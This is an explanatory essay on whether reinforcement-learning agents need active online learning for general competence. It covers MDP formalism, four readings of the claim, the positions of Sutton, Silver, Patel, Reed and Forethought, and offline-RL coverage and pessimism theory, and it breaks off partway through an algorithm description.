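# Is active online learning necessary for general competence in agents?

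## What does it mean to say that active online learning is necessary?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions in an environment to collect as much reward as possible over time. In online learning, the agent's own actions produce the data, and it can use earlier results to choose later actions. In offline learning, the agent gets a fixed record of past behaviour and can't add to it. The question is whether an agent can become good at a wide range of tasks from records alone, or must at some point act and observe the results. Researchers disagree, partly because they interpret the question differently.

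People face a similar choice when they learn a job. In *Does an instructional video as a stand-alone tool promote the acquisition*, Ott, Demare and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which 78 final-year medical students had to learn to put a needle into the bone at the top of the upper arm, an emergency route into the bloodstream. One group watched a ten-minute video. The other spent ten minutes alone with the device and an artificial bone, without instructions. In a test straight afterwards, the video group averaged 14.8 out of 20 and the practice group 7.7. In a second trial, 60 other students did both, one right after the other, and averaged 16.5 whichever came first.

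So the students who watched the video did much better than those who practiced. But all the students had handled the same device a year earlier, in a 20-minute session on the shin bone, so the video group wasn't learning from a recording alone. The practice group had nobody to tell them whether they had found the right spot, so it was a poor test of learning by doing. And the team behind the video included people who had done the procedure on patients. *A flipped classroom, same-level peer-assisted learning approach to clinical skill teaching* ranks observation below hands-on practice for gaining proficiency but counts both as indispensable. The same complications arise with machines, and stating them exactly takes a little formalism.

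### The formal setting

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five components:

- a set of states (for a treatment problem, the possible conditions of the patient);
- a set of actions (the drugs a doctor could give);
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
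- a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes a reward $t$ steps away count for $\gamma^t$ of an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state, a probability for each action. The value function measures how good a policy is, as the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

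$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

Since no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is called the effective horizon. It is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to consider, and it equals 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The other common version has no discount and divides experience into episodes of $H$ steps. In both versions, at least one policy is optimal from every state.

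An agent that already knew the transition probabilities and rewards could compute an optimal policy from them without learning anything. This is called planning. The agent has to learn because it doesn't know the transition probabilities, and the two protocols differ in how it can find out about them.

In the online setting, the agent plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. At the start of each episode, it picks a policy to run, using everything it saw in earlier episodes. It can reach a state only by acting, and at first it doesn't know which states it can reach or how. It also has to divide its effort between exploration (acquiring information) and exploitation (collecting reward with the information it has).

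In the offline setting, the agent gets $N$ recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. One or more earlier "behaviour policies" chose the actions. The goal is still to find a policy whose value is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. But a better policy would visit a different mix of states from the one in the record (distribution shift), and the record may contain few or none of the states it would visit (poor coverage).

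### Four claims under one name

"Active online learning is necessary" can mean at least four things:

1. Somebody must have interacted with the world to produce the data.
2. The agent itself must interact with its environment during training.
3. The agent must explore deliberately, which means taking some actions for the information they bring.
4. The agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, must go on changing after deployment.

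Evidence for one of these four often has no bearing on the others, but they are easy to confuse because a toddler does all four at once.

The weakest of the four claims is that somebody must have interacted with the environment. Even this has exceptions, because where people wrote the rules, as in chess, a planner needs no record of anyone playing. Nor does the claim imply that the agent that explores must be the one that learns. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), agents trained passively on another agent's exploration data generally did better than the agent that gathered it.

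An agent can also interact with its environment without deliberately exploring it. Chen and colleagues consider a third protocol, in which the learner can request a sample from a simulator for any state and action. This learner interacts constantly but has no exploration problem, because it doesn't have to work out how to reach a state before sampling it. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) cites an earlier result that, even without a simulator, efficient online learning doesn't always need explicit exploration, such as occasional random actions. The variety in the agent's ordinary behaviour can be enough.

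A company might build a chatbot in three stages. First, it trains a neural network to predict the next word in a very large body of human-written text, which produces a base model. Next, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, human raters or an automatic checker score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Finally, the company freezes the weights and releases the chatbot.

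The text records people building, measuring, arguing and making mistakes, so somebody certainly interacted with the world. The model itself interacted only in the second stage. It probably didn't explore deliberately, at least in the plain version of this training, where its answers vary because of random sampling and nothing computes which answer would be most informative to try. Its weights do not change after release. If a user corrects it, it may do better for the rest of the conversation, but this is in-context learning, which relies on the correction being in the model's input.

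The company did use online training, but whether the chatbot needed it depends on what the base model could have done without it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) leaves this question open for causal reasoning. According to the paper, the vast majority of a language model's learning happens in the passive phase, and it is unclear whether the later tuning unlocks causal abilities.

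Their own experiments separate the claims more clearly than the chatbot example does. They built a small world of five variables with hidden causal links, and changed the links in every episode. An expert program changed each variable in turn to work out the links, then made the best move to raise a target variable. The agent learned only by copying records of this expert (behaviour cloning). Variable D never influenced variable E in the training episodes, but in the test episodes the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent experimented, found the link it had never seen in training, and came close to the best possible reward.

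So an agent that never acted during training, and whose weights were fixed at the test, explored deliberately once it had the chance. It also had to: Lampinen and colleagues found that watching the variables at test time, without intervening, was no substitute. A claim that agents must explore therefore needs a date attached, before deployment or after. (The setting was generous. The agent had an unlimited supply of flawless demonstrations, which few textbooks offer.)

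### Impossible, or only unaffordable

"Necessary" can also be meant in a stronger or a weaker sense. In the stronger sense, no method could produce general competence without interaction, however much data the learner had. In the weaker sense, some method could, but it would take more resources than anyone will commit.

A hospital whose records contain no case of drug B being used for a certain condition illustrates the strong sense. The records would be the same whether B cures these patients or kills them, so no algorithm can tell which is true from the records, even with a million more of the same kind. A trial of B would help, but anyone could run it. The impossibility is therefore real, but it shows only that somebody has to interact, not that the learner must. It also disappears once the data cover what a good policy would do. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive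 Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes coverage of a single optimal policy as arguably the weakest condition for learning the optimal value accurately.

Most theorems in the field are about price. They concern sample complexity, the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. Chen and colleagues show, for instance, that an online algorithm with a good enough performance guarantee needs on the order of

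$$K \approx \frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $S$ and $A$ count the states and actions. Take 1,000 states, 10 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a tolerance of 1 (out of a possible total reward of 10). Leaving out constants and logarithms, that makes ten million episodes. A game simulator can get through them. A hospital can't.

A theorem that gives a finite data requirement for a task implies that the task is possible, and a difference between two such requirements means that one method needs less data. *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a learner that starts from a fixed dataset and may add a few well-chosen interactions. Under its assumptions, the data requirement grows with the square of the effective horizon, compared with the fourth power for purely offline learning. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that factor drops from a hundred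 million to ten thousand, which is a large reduction but does not prove that the offline learner fails.

If the required number of samples is infinite, a sample complexity result establishes impossibility. If the number grows exponentially with the horizon, the task is possible in principle but infeasible in practice.

Some samples are also harder to collect than others, which can favor offline learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples: a robot can't crash thousands of times, and a medical system can't try arbitrary treatments. Yin and colleagues call most real-life reinforcement learning problems offline, because experiments are often unsafe, illegal or costly. In such fields a million old records may be easier to get than a hundred new trials, so we learn very little by comparing only the number of samples each method needs.

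### What counts as general competence

The last vague term is "general competence", which some definitions measure by breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and visual processing. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

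One of the ten is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, and both models scored zero on it. A system that retains nothing from its recent experience can't score above 90% on this scale. The definition therefore makes some learning after deployment part of competence, which nearly settles the fourth claim by stipulation. It doesn't fully settle it, because the tests measure what a system remembers, and memories can be stored outside the weights. The definition is much less demanding about learning by acting. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that it never states whether performance in response to prompts is enough. If it is, a system could score well without ever choosing an action and dealing with the consequences, which would weaken the case for learning from consequences.

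Another approach tests the system on tasks it has not met before. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the well-educated adult as a yardstick, arguing that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, and favours speed of adaptation to new tasks. This makes learning part of what is measured. A system with frozen weights can still score, but only through what it picks up within the task. The question about training is then whether records can teach an agent *how to learn*. The five-variable experiment suggests they sometimes can.

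The most demanding definitions ask for near-optimal performance across a whole class of problems. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, fix one environment and vary the goals. Their agent receives a goal $\psi$, which may be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, and its policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi')$$

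for every such goal, where $\delta$ is the failure rate relative to the best possible agent. They prove that any policy meeting this standard contains a world model, a predictor of what follows from each action. The proof offers the agent either-or goals and reads off, from its choices, which outcome is likelier. In a finite, fully observed environment where every state can be reached from every other, this recovers each transition probability $P$ to within

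$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an even-odds transition, a 10% failure rate and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07.

The theorem holds however the agent was trained. It therefore specifies what a general agent must have learned, but not whether the agent learned it from records or from its own actions. It does make the question more precise, because the information about transitions has to come from somewhere and one can ask whether a given dataset contains it. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) treats even this standard as unattainable when it must hold uniformly over all goals, and instead considers guarantees for particular transitions.

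At the far end, the class includes every environment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of AIXI, an idealised agent that exists only as mathematics and is meant to operate in all computable environments. Such an agent has to find out which environment it is in, so interaction after deployment is necessary more or less by definition. However, a fixed rule that maps histories to actions could identify the environment without any change of weights.

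If we take the standard literally, online learners fail it too. Suppose an environment has two doors, one fatal and one leading to the reward, and a second environment looks the same but has the doors swapped. No policy does well in both, and an online learner that picks the fatal door dies before it can use what it learned. A definition that leaves the question open to evidence has to require only good performance on a wide range of tasks, including some that were absent from training, and allow failure on the rest.

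## Who holds that agents must learn from their own experience, and who disagrees?

The best-known advocates of learning from experience are Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, and his former student David Silver, who worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI is close to the limit of what it can learn from human data, and that agents will have to generate the rest of their training data by acting.

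They concede at the start that language models have reached "a sweeping level of generality" and that "imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level". They doubt that imitation alone can take a system beyond people in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, so their thesis is about superhuman ability. If general competence means doing well at a wide range of tasks, they come close to granting that an agent can get it from human records.

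Their first argument is that most of the data good enough to improve a strong agent is already used up or soon will be, and that new theorems and inventions are by definition in no existing record. An agent's own experience doesn't run out this way, because a better agent gets into situations that a weaker one never reached. Their main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

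Silver and Sutton's second argument is that agents should learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened. If an expert scores an agent's proposals before anyone has tried them, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. For example, an expert who only reads a cake recipe might reject it because it looks wrong on paper, while someone who eats the cake can report that it tastes good.

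They also argue from the history of ideas. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Human thought advanced from one to the other through experiment. Without experiments, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

This last argument supports only the first of the four claims, that somebody must interact with the world, since a student today can learn quantum mechanics from a textbook. The other two arguments support the second claim, that the agent itself must interact during training. The paper adds the third claim when it calls for exploration methods that find behaviour very unlike a human's. It also discusses lifelong learning, but it does not make the fourth claim, that weights must keep changing after deployment.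 A footnote allows an agent to adapt "by any means", including in-context learning.

### Sutton's harder line

Speaking for himself in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton went further and denied that language models are even a good starting point. They learn to predict what a person would say, which in his view doesn't amount to knowing what would happen: "You're mimicking things that have a model of the world: people."

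Sutton considers intelligence the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal, because the prediction has no influence on what comes next. Without a goal, he argues, no action is better than another. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can check its guesses, but he says nothing defines the right thing to say in ordinary conversation. Patel suggested that imitation might still provide a prior, a reasonable first guess that later learning could improve. Sutton rejected this because he thinks a prior has to be a belief about something that can turn out true or false.

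Patel's best reply was that developers already add the missing goal. They train a language model further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the resulting system wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because it means working out the consequences of known rules, which is closer to planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. His answer is consistent, but it weakens the paper he wrote with Silver, which uses a mathematics program as its main example.

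Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks children learn a lot by imitation, starting with the sounds their mothers make. Sutton sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes with no example to copy, and he regards school as a late exception that a theory of learning should ignore. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said, and he thinks understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

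### Two laboratories and a position paper

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's startup, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. The lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* traces the programme to the founders' "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is too large for any model to learn in advance. A month earlier, Sutton had argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

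Sutton sketched the design in *The Oak Architecture*, a NeurIPS 2025 abstract. The agent learns a world model and plans with it, and every component keeps learning. The agent continually creates abstractions, so it can reason about both a flight between two cities and the next movement of a limb. The system also learns a separate step size for each weight, which controls how far a new example can move that weight.

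Sutton explained the step sizes in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia. Updating a present-day network on one new example can destroy much of what it had learned. With tiny step sizes on most weights, the new example would change only the few weights that matter. Javed said that these methods couldn't simply be added to an existing model, which would have to learn from scratch with them. Their target is a trillion-parameter model on 20 watts, which Javed called impossible with current technology but plausible in five to ten years. Sutton described what they have now as "a vision and inklings". Oak Lab's work is based on the case for experience but doesn't yet provide evidence for it.

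Oak Lab's founders insist most on the fourth claim. "We can do as much pre-training as we want. That's okay," Javed said on the same podcast, but he objects that the model then stops learning. Sutton agreed that prior knowledge and new learning needn't conflict in principle, but said that people who were fond of human knowledge have tended to neglect learning in practice.

Silver's own company, a London laboratory, has chosen a different starting point for the "superlearner" it is building: "No pre-training. No imitation." Huang and Lin, who announce their firm's investment in the company in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the system will discover everything, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, through the consequences of its own actions. This is the strongest form of the second claim, but Huang and Lin also say that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach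 it". Sutton and Javed distrust worlds that people build, and want an agent to practise in simulators it has learned from its own experience, because it can then correct them when they are wrong.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, also put reward before imitation, but they focus more narrowly on how language models learn to reason. They tested models on algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and found that the models' reasoning transferred poorly. They hypothesize that next-word prediction entangles reasoning with knowledge. They therefore propose training a model to reason by reinforcement learning from scratch, on artificial tasks of increasing difficulty, and giving it a separate memory for looking up facts.

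So the model in this proposal must act during training, as the second claim requires, but it can do so entirely in made-up exercises. Its knowledge of the world could still come from records. The experiments show a weakness in existing models, but the proposed cause and fix are conjectures.

### Practice on tasks that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed reaches a similar conclusion by way of economics. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is arguing against a common forecast, in which AI systems learn to do AI research, improve themselves inside a data centre, and soon surpass people at everything. He thinks they would mostly get better at the tests available in the data centre. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

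Reed argues that AI systems are good at what developers have let them practise, so their abilities are uneven. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, where one engineer spends a week on an environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. If skills transferred easily between tasks, he would expect AI companies to have shown it by now.

For most jobs, he continues, the material for practice doesn't exist. Programmers leave their work behind as text, so a model that predicts code is doing something close to programming. Other professions mostly leave advice and commentary. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that startups raising money have nothing like the site where programmers share code. He compares training a language model for such work to training AlphaZero on chess commentary. Learning from less data doesn't solve the problem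 if no relevant data exist.

He also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. One reason is that researchers inside a data centre can't tell whether what succeeds in a simulation would succeed in the real world. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. The other reason is that some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, whether a product is good depends on what millions of buyers prefer, and they reveal this only by choosing whether to buy it.

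Reed concludes that AI systems must work in the economy, but most of his argument supports only the first claim. In a footnote, he allows that an AI company could build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, in which case the workers would do the interacting. The same footnote gives the second claim some support. In it, Reed credits Herbie Bradley with the point that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift in response to AI. Records from before the shift would then miss the tasks that matter after it. Reed tells readers to discount his argument because he would welcome its conclusion.

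Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answers the data objection in general. It agrees with Reed that a system superhuman at AI research would at first lack data for most other jobs, but disagrees about how much data the system would need.

The reply depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savannah, yet it also works for string theory. Forethought therefore expects AI researchers in a data centre to develop an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does and carries over to ordinary work, even if the trained networks don't. They could refine it on coding and mathematics, then test it on a video game, accounting software and a few real-world tasks.

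With such an algorithm, developers would need only a modest amount of recording. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the developers would have about 300 years of experience per job. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the burst of self-improvement. This forecast is consistent with the second claim for the digital tasks on which the system practises, but largely contradicts it for the jobs themselves, which the system could learn from recordings of people doing them.

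Reed anticipated part of this. He doubts that anyone can develop a superb learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems to try it on, and Forethought answers that digital tasks are varied enough. His point about markets is harder to answer, because recordings of people at work don't show how buyers would react to something that nobody has sold. Forethought also bases its numbers on an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. It accepts that a shortage of data might cause significant delay at the earlier stage, before AI matches human AI researchers.

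### Train in many environments, then freeze the weights

According to Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, AI companies are betting on a middle position. They train models by reinforcement learning on millions of tasks with checkable results, spread over thousands of artificial environments. They hope this produces a general ability to make plans, recover from mistakes and learn new things within a session, so that they can then freeze the weights. They are in effect betting that the second claim is true and the fourth is false.

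Patel gives the optimists' case before he argues against it. The optimists argue that models need enormous amounts of data in training, but the company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users need the model to learn quickly within a session, and models have been getting better at this. A new employee may need six months on the job to become useful, but a model could learn the same job without any change to its weights if six months of experience fitted into its input.

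The essay attributes this view to the laboratories as a group. Of the executives it names, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes closest to it. Reed says that when Patel pressed him on whether reinforcement learning generalises, Amodei kept comparing it with how GPT-2-era language models generalised from pretraining. Reed thought the comparison was weak.

Patel objects that a task must be repeatable as well as checkable. To train a model on programming, a company can make a thousand identical copies of a software project, let a thousand agents attempt the same change, and see which actions made the difference. It can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would block them. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary websites and applications than to write code, even though it is easy to check whether an order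 went through.

Engineers can get round that problem by building copies of the websites, but they can't copy an election, a court case or a new company. Each attempt takes months or years, the world has changed by the next one, and no one can rerun an attempt with one decision made differently. Patel argues that agents in these domains have to learn from a small amount of real interaction, because the information isn't available anywhere else. He compares today's models to a "genius grad student who has never been allowed to take an internship". He also thinks that what an agent learns must end up in its weights, because its input can't keep growing forever.

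This commits Patel to the second claim, for tasks that can't be replayed, and to the fourth. But he leaves the central question open. He calls it an empirical matter whether more training in artificial environments would produce agents that can cope with elections and companies. His evidence that it wouldn't is thin. Amodei once told him that models may do worse on long inputs if they were trained on short ones, and Patel infers from this that skill at short tasks may not extend to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

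Patel argued for learning on the job in an earlier essay, and the replies to it also apply here. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. One student tries and fails, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries without having practiced. Zvi answers in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that a model has advantages no music student has: the notes can run to millions of words, the model can write itself new tools, and the teacher can send in the same student in the same mental state as often as necessary.

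Zvi also quotes two researchers who accept more of Patel's case. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that people learn on the job by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and get less from each adjustment, but he thinks both are mainly differences of degree. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, differs from Patel mostly about the date. He expects flexible online learning to arrive soon after AI begins to speed up AI research. In the forecast, developers fine-tune models on new data every week, and later every day, including more and more real-world data from the job.

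### Learning from other people's exploration

None of these people claims that recorded data alone will be enough for everything. The strongest argument for passive data is that exploration takes a lot of time and resources, and people have already done a lot of it, so a learner can learn from the results.

Patel made this argument in an interview with Sutton, using an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no individual could reason it all out. People discover how to do it over many generations. A young hunter imitates the elders and perhaps makes small changes. Earlier generations explored, as the first claim requires, but the young hunter gets most of the benefit without repeating it. Sutton accepted this account of culture and called it "a small thing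 on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

Alfred Lin, a host of Sequoia's podcast, made a similar point about school, where a pupil can learn 10,000 years of human knowledge much faster than by experience. Javed agreed that agents should learn from human culture, as part of their experience. Oak Lab and the defenders of recorded data therefore hold fairly similar views, at least about learning what people already know. But Javed said that changing how a whole field thinks also requires forming new abstractions, and that current systems completely lack this skill.

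The second half of the argument for passive learning is that a model trained on these records needs little further training to adapt. Patel argues that imitation provides a useful prior because reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. An untrained network that types random letters will practically never prove a theorem, so it has no success to learn from. A model trained on many proofs will solve some problems, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

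In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as a very short form of reinforcement learning: "The episode is a token long." (A token is a word or part of a word.) He compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but didn't lead civilisation into a dead end. He still sees a role for interaction, but only after the model has learned a great deal from records, and he thinks it obvious that this imitation can help models to learn from real outcomes later. He expects language models to reach artificial general intelligence first, and then to build successors along the lines that Sutton wants.

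The five-variable experiment by Lampinen and colleagues supports a stronger version of the argument, that an agent can learn from records both the results of exploration and how to explore.

### The facts in dispute

These views part on several points of fact:

- **What records can contain.** Reed holds that records of most jobs describe the work without showing how to do it, and that some of the necessary information doesn't exist before deployment. Forethought expects companies to be able to record what they need within months.
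- **Whether a system can surpass people without its own experience of the world.** Silver and Sutton think that human data and human judgement set a ceiling. Forethought agrees that data above the human level are harder to produce, but expects AI to make them, partly by thinking for longer and partly by reinforcement learning on artificial tasks.
- **Whether imitation is a good start.** Patel says that it gives reinforcement learning successes to build on. Han and colleagues suspect that it ties reasoning to particular knowledge, and Silver's laboratory intends to do without it.
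- **How far skills spread from environments that can be replayed.** The laboratories' bet requires them to reach businesses, courtrooms and elections. Patel's essay gives reasons to doubt that they will.
- **Whether learning within a task can replace changes to the weights.** The laboratories' bet assumes that it largely can, given enough room in the model's input. Patel, Sutton and Javed say that it can't.

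## When is a fixed dataset enough to learn a good policy?

How much an agent can learn from a fixed dataset depends on what the dataset contains. For a single task in a fully observable environment, theorists can say which datasets are good enough and roughly how many records a learner needs. These results are mainly relevant to the second claim, that the agent itself must interact during training.

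### A lock with twenty steps

Suppose a lock has 20 steps, and at each step the agent presses a red or a green button. One button takes it to the next step. The other leads to a dead end, which the agent can recognise but can't leave until the episode ends. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing all 20 steps and nothing otherwise, and the correct button for each step is the same in every episode.

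An agent that presses at random opens the lock once in $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 episodes on average. A log of such play must contain about 3.1 million episodes to have a 95% chance of including a success. An offline learner needs only one success, because the lock is deterministic and the learner can repeat the same 20 presses.

A systematic explorer does far better than random play. It presses red at each new step, and if that leads to a dead end, it presses green there in the next episode and moves on. Each failure reveals the correct button for one step, so the explorer fails at most 20 times and opens the lock by the 21st episode. If the correct buttons are chosen by coin flips, it needs 11 episodes on average.

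If the explorer gives its log of 21 or fewer episodes to an offline learner, the learner can open the lock on its first try. A log of 100,000 random episodes would probably have been useless to it. The offline learner's success therefore depends on which policy gathered the data.

(A learner that knows that exactly one button is correct at each step can also use a near miss. An episode that reaches the last step and fails there reveals the whole code, and random play produces one that gets this far every 524,288 episodes. General-purpose algorithms can't assume this, so they need records of the good actions themselves.)

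### Measuring coverage

Theorists measure coverage by comparing two frequencies. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted as they are in the value function. Let $d^{b}(s,a)$ be the share of the records that show this action in this state, where $b$ stands for the behaviour policy that produced them. The concentrability coefficient of $\pi$ is the largest ratio between the two:

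$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{b}(s,a)}.$$

If a policy spends 20% of its time on some state-action pair and that pair makes up 2% of the records, the ratio is 10. If the policy uses a pair that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite. Pairs that the policy never uses don't affect the coefficient, however rare they are in the data. The coefficient can't fall below 1, because the shares of time and the shares of records each add up to 1.

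$C^{*}$ is the coefficient of an optimal policy. When it is close to 1, the data look much like an expert's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues note that simply imitating the expert may then be enough. In tasks with episodes, the definition compares the frequencies separately at each step and takes the largest ratio. For the lock, this gives:

| Who produced the log | Episodes needed | $C^{*}$ |
|---|---|---|
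| Somebody who knows the code | 1 | 1 |
| A systematic explorer | at most 21 | at most 21 |
| Somebody pressing at random | 1,048,576 on average | 1,048,576 |
| Somebody who always gets the first button wrong | no number is enough | infinite |

A dataset can cover one good policy without covering any others. The log of a single success has $C^{*} = 1$, but its coefficient is infinite for any policy that presses a different button at any step. All-policy concentrability is the largest coefficient among the policies under consideration, so it is finite only if the data include everything that any of those policies might do.

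Yin and colleagues rank the usual assumptions about data coverage from strongest to weakest. The strongest is that the behaviour policy takes every action in every reachable state with positive probability. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 state-action pairs, so the rarest can make up at most one record in 10,000. The second assumption is that the all-policy coefficient is finite. The weakest is only that the data include the states and actions that one optimal policy would visit and take.

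Poor coverage may come from the environment or from how somebody gathered the data. One way to tell is coverability, which *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* (Liu, Viano and Cevher, 2023) defines as the lowest all-policy coefficient that any dataset could achieve. For the lock it is at most 4, because each step has only two situations (still in play or at a dead end) and two buttons, and a dataset with equal numbers of all four combinations has no ratio above 4. The coefficient of a million for random play is therefore due to the random play, not the lock.

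Coverage also applies to single actions rather than whole episodes. Suppose one operator presses the first ten buttons correctly and stops, while another starts halfway through the sequence and presses the last ten correctly. Neither opens the lock from the beginning, but their combined records contain every correct action, so a learner can join the two halves into a full solution.

### Why the learner should be pessimistic

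The obvious way of using a dataset can fail even when the data cover the best option very well. Suppose a hospital has given drug A to 1,000 patients and drug B to one. The true average improvement is 1 point with A and 0 with B, and individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The hospital doesn't know the true averages, so it picks the drug with the higher average in its records.

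About 16% of the time, the one patient on B does better than the average patient on A, so the hospital picks the wrong drug. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss in this example is at least 0.075 points no matter how many patients have taken A, even though $C^{*}$ is almost exactly 1.

The remedy is to be pessimistic about anything that has few records. For each drug $a$, the hospital computes the average result $\bar r_a$, subtracts a penalty $b_a$ for uncertainty, and then picks the drug with the highest lower bound $L_a = \bar r_a - b_a$. One suitable penalty is

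$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}},$$

where $N_a$ is the number of records for the drug, $A$ is the number of drugs and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With two drugs and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.10 for drug A and 3.19 for drug B. If the patient on B improved by 1.5 points, B's lower bound is −1.69. A's lower bound is about 0.9, so the hospital picks A.

This works with coverage of the good option alone. Call the good drug $g$ and the drug that the hospital picks $c$. With high probability, every drug's true average $r$ lies within one penalty of its recorded average, and then

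$$r_g \;\le\; L_g + 2b_g \;\le\; L_c + 2b_g \;\le\; r_c + 2b_g.$$

The first step holds because the true average of $g$ is at most one penalty above its recorded average, and so at most two penalties above its lower bound. The second holds because the hospital picked the drug with the highest lower bound. The third holds because the true average of $c$ is no lower than its lower bound. So the hospital loses at most $2b_g$, which is 0.2 points here. This limit depends only on the penalty for $g$, so it doesn't matter how few records the other drugs have.

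The argument doesn't depend on $g$ being the best drug, so a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as every option with plenty of records. But it can't discover a good option that has hardly any records. If B were the better drug, the hospital would still pick A, and only giving B to more patients could correct the mistake.

Online algorithms often add a bonus for uncertainty, where offline algorithms subtract a similar term as a penalty. An online learner that overrates an untested drug tries it and uses the result to correct its estimate, while an offline learner recommends the drug and gets no further data to reveal the mistake.

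### Pessimism over many steps

In a task with many steps, the learner doesn't know what each action leads to, and a mistake about one state spoils its estimates for all the states that lead there. Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm that applies the same idea at every step:

1. For each state and action, count the records and estimate the transition probabilities $\hat P$ from how often each next state followed.
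2. Set all value estimates $\hat Q(s,a)$ to zero.
3. Update each estimate to the immediate reward, plus the discounted average value of the next states, minus a penalty. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.
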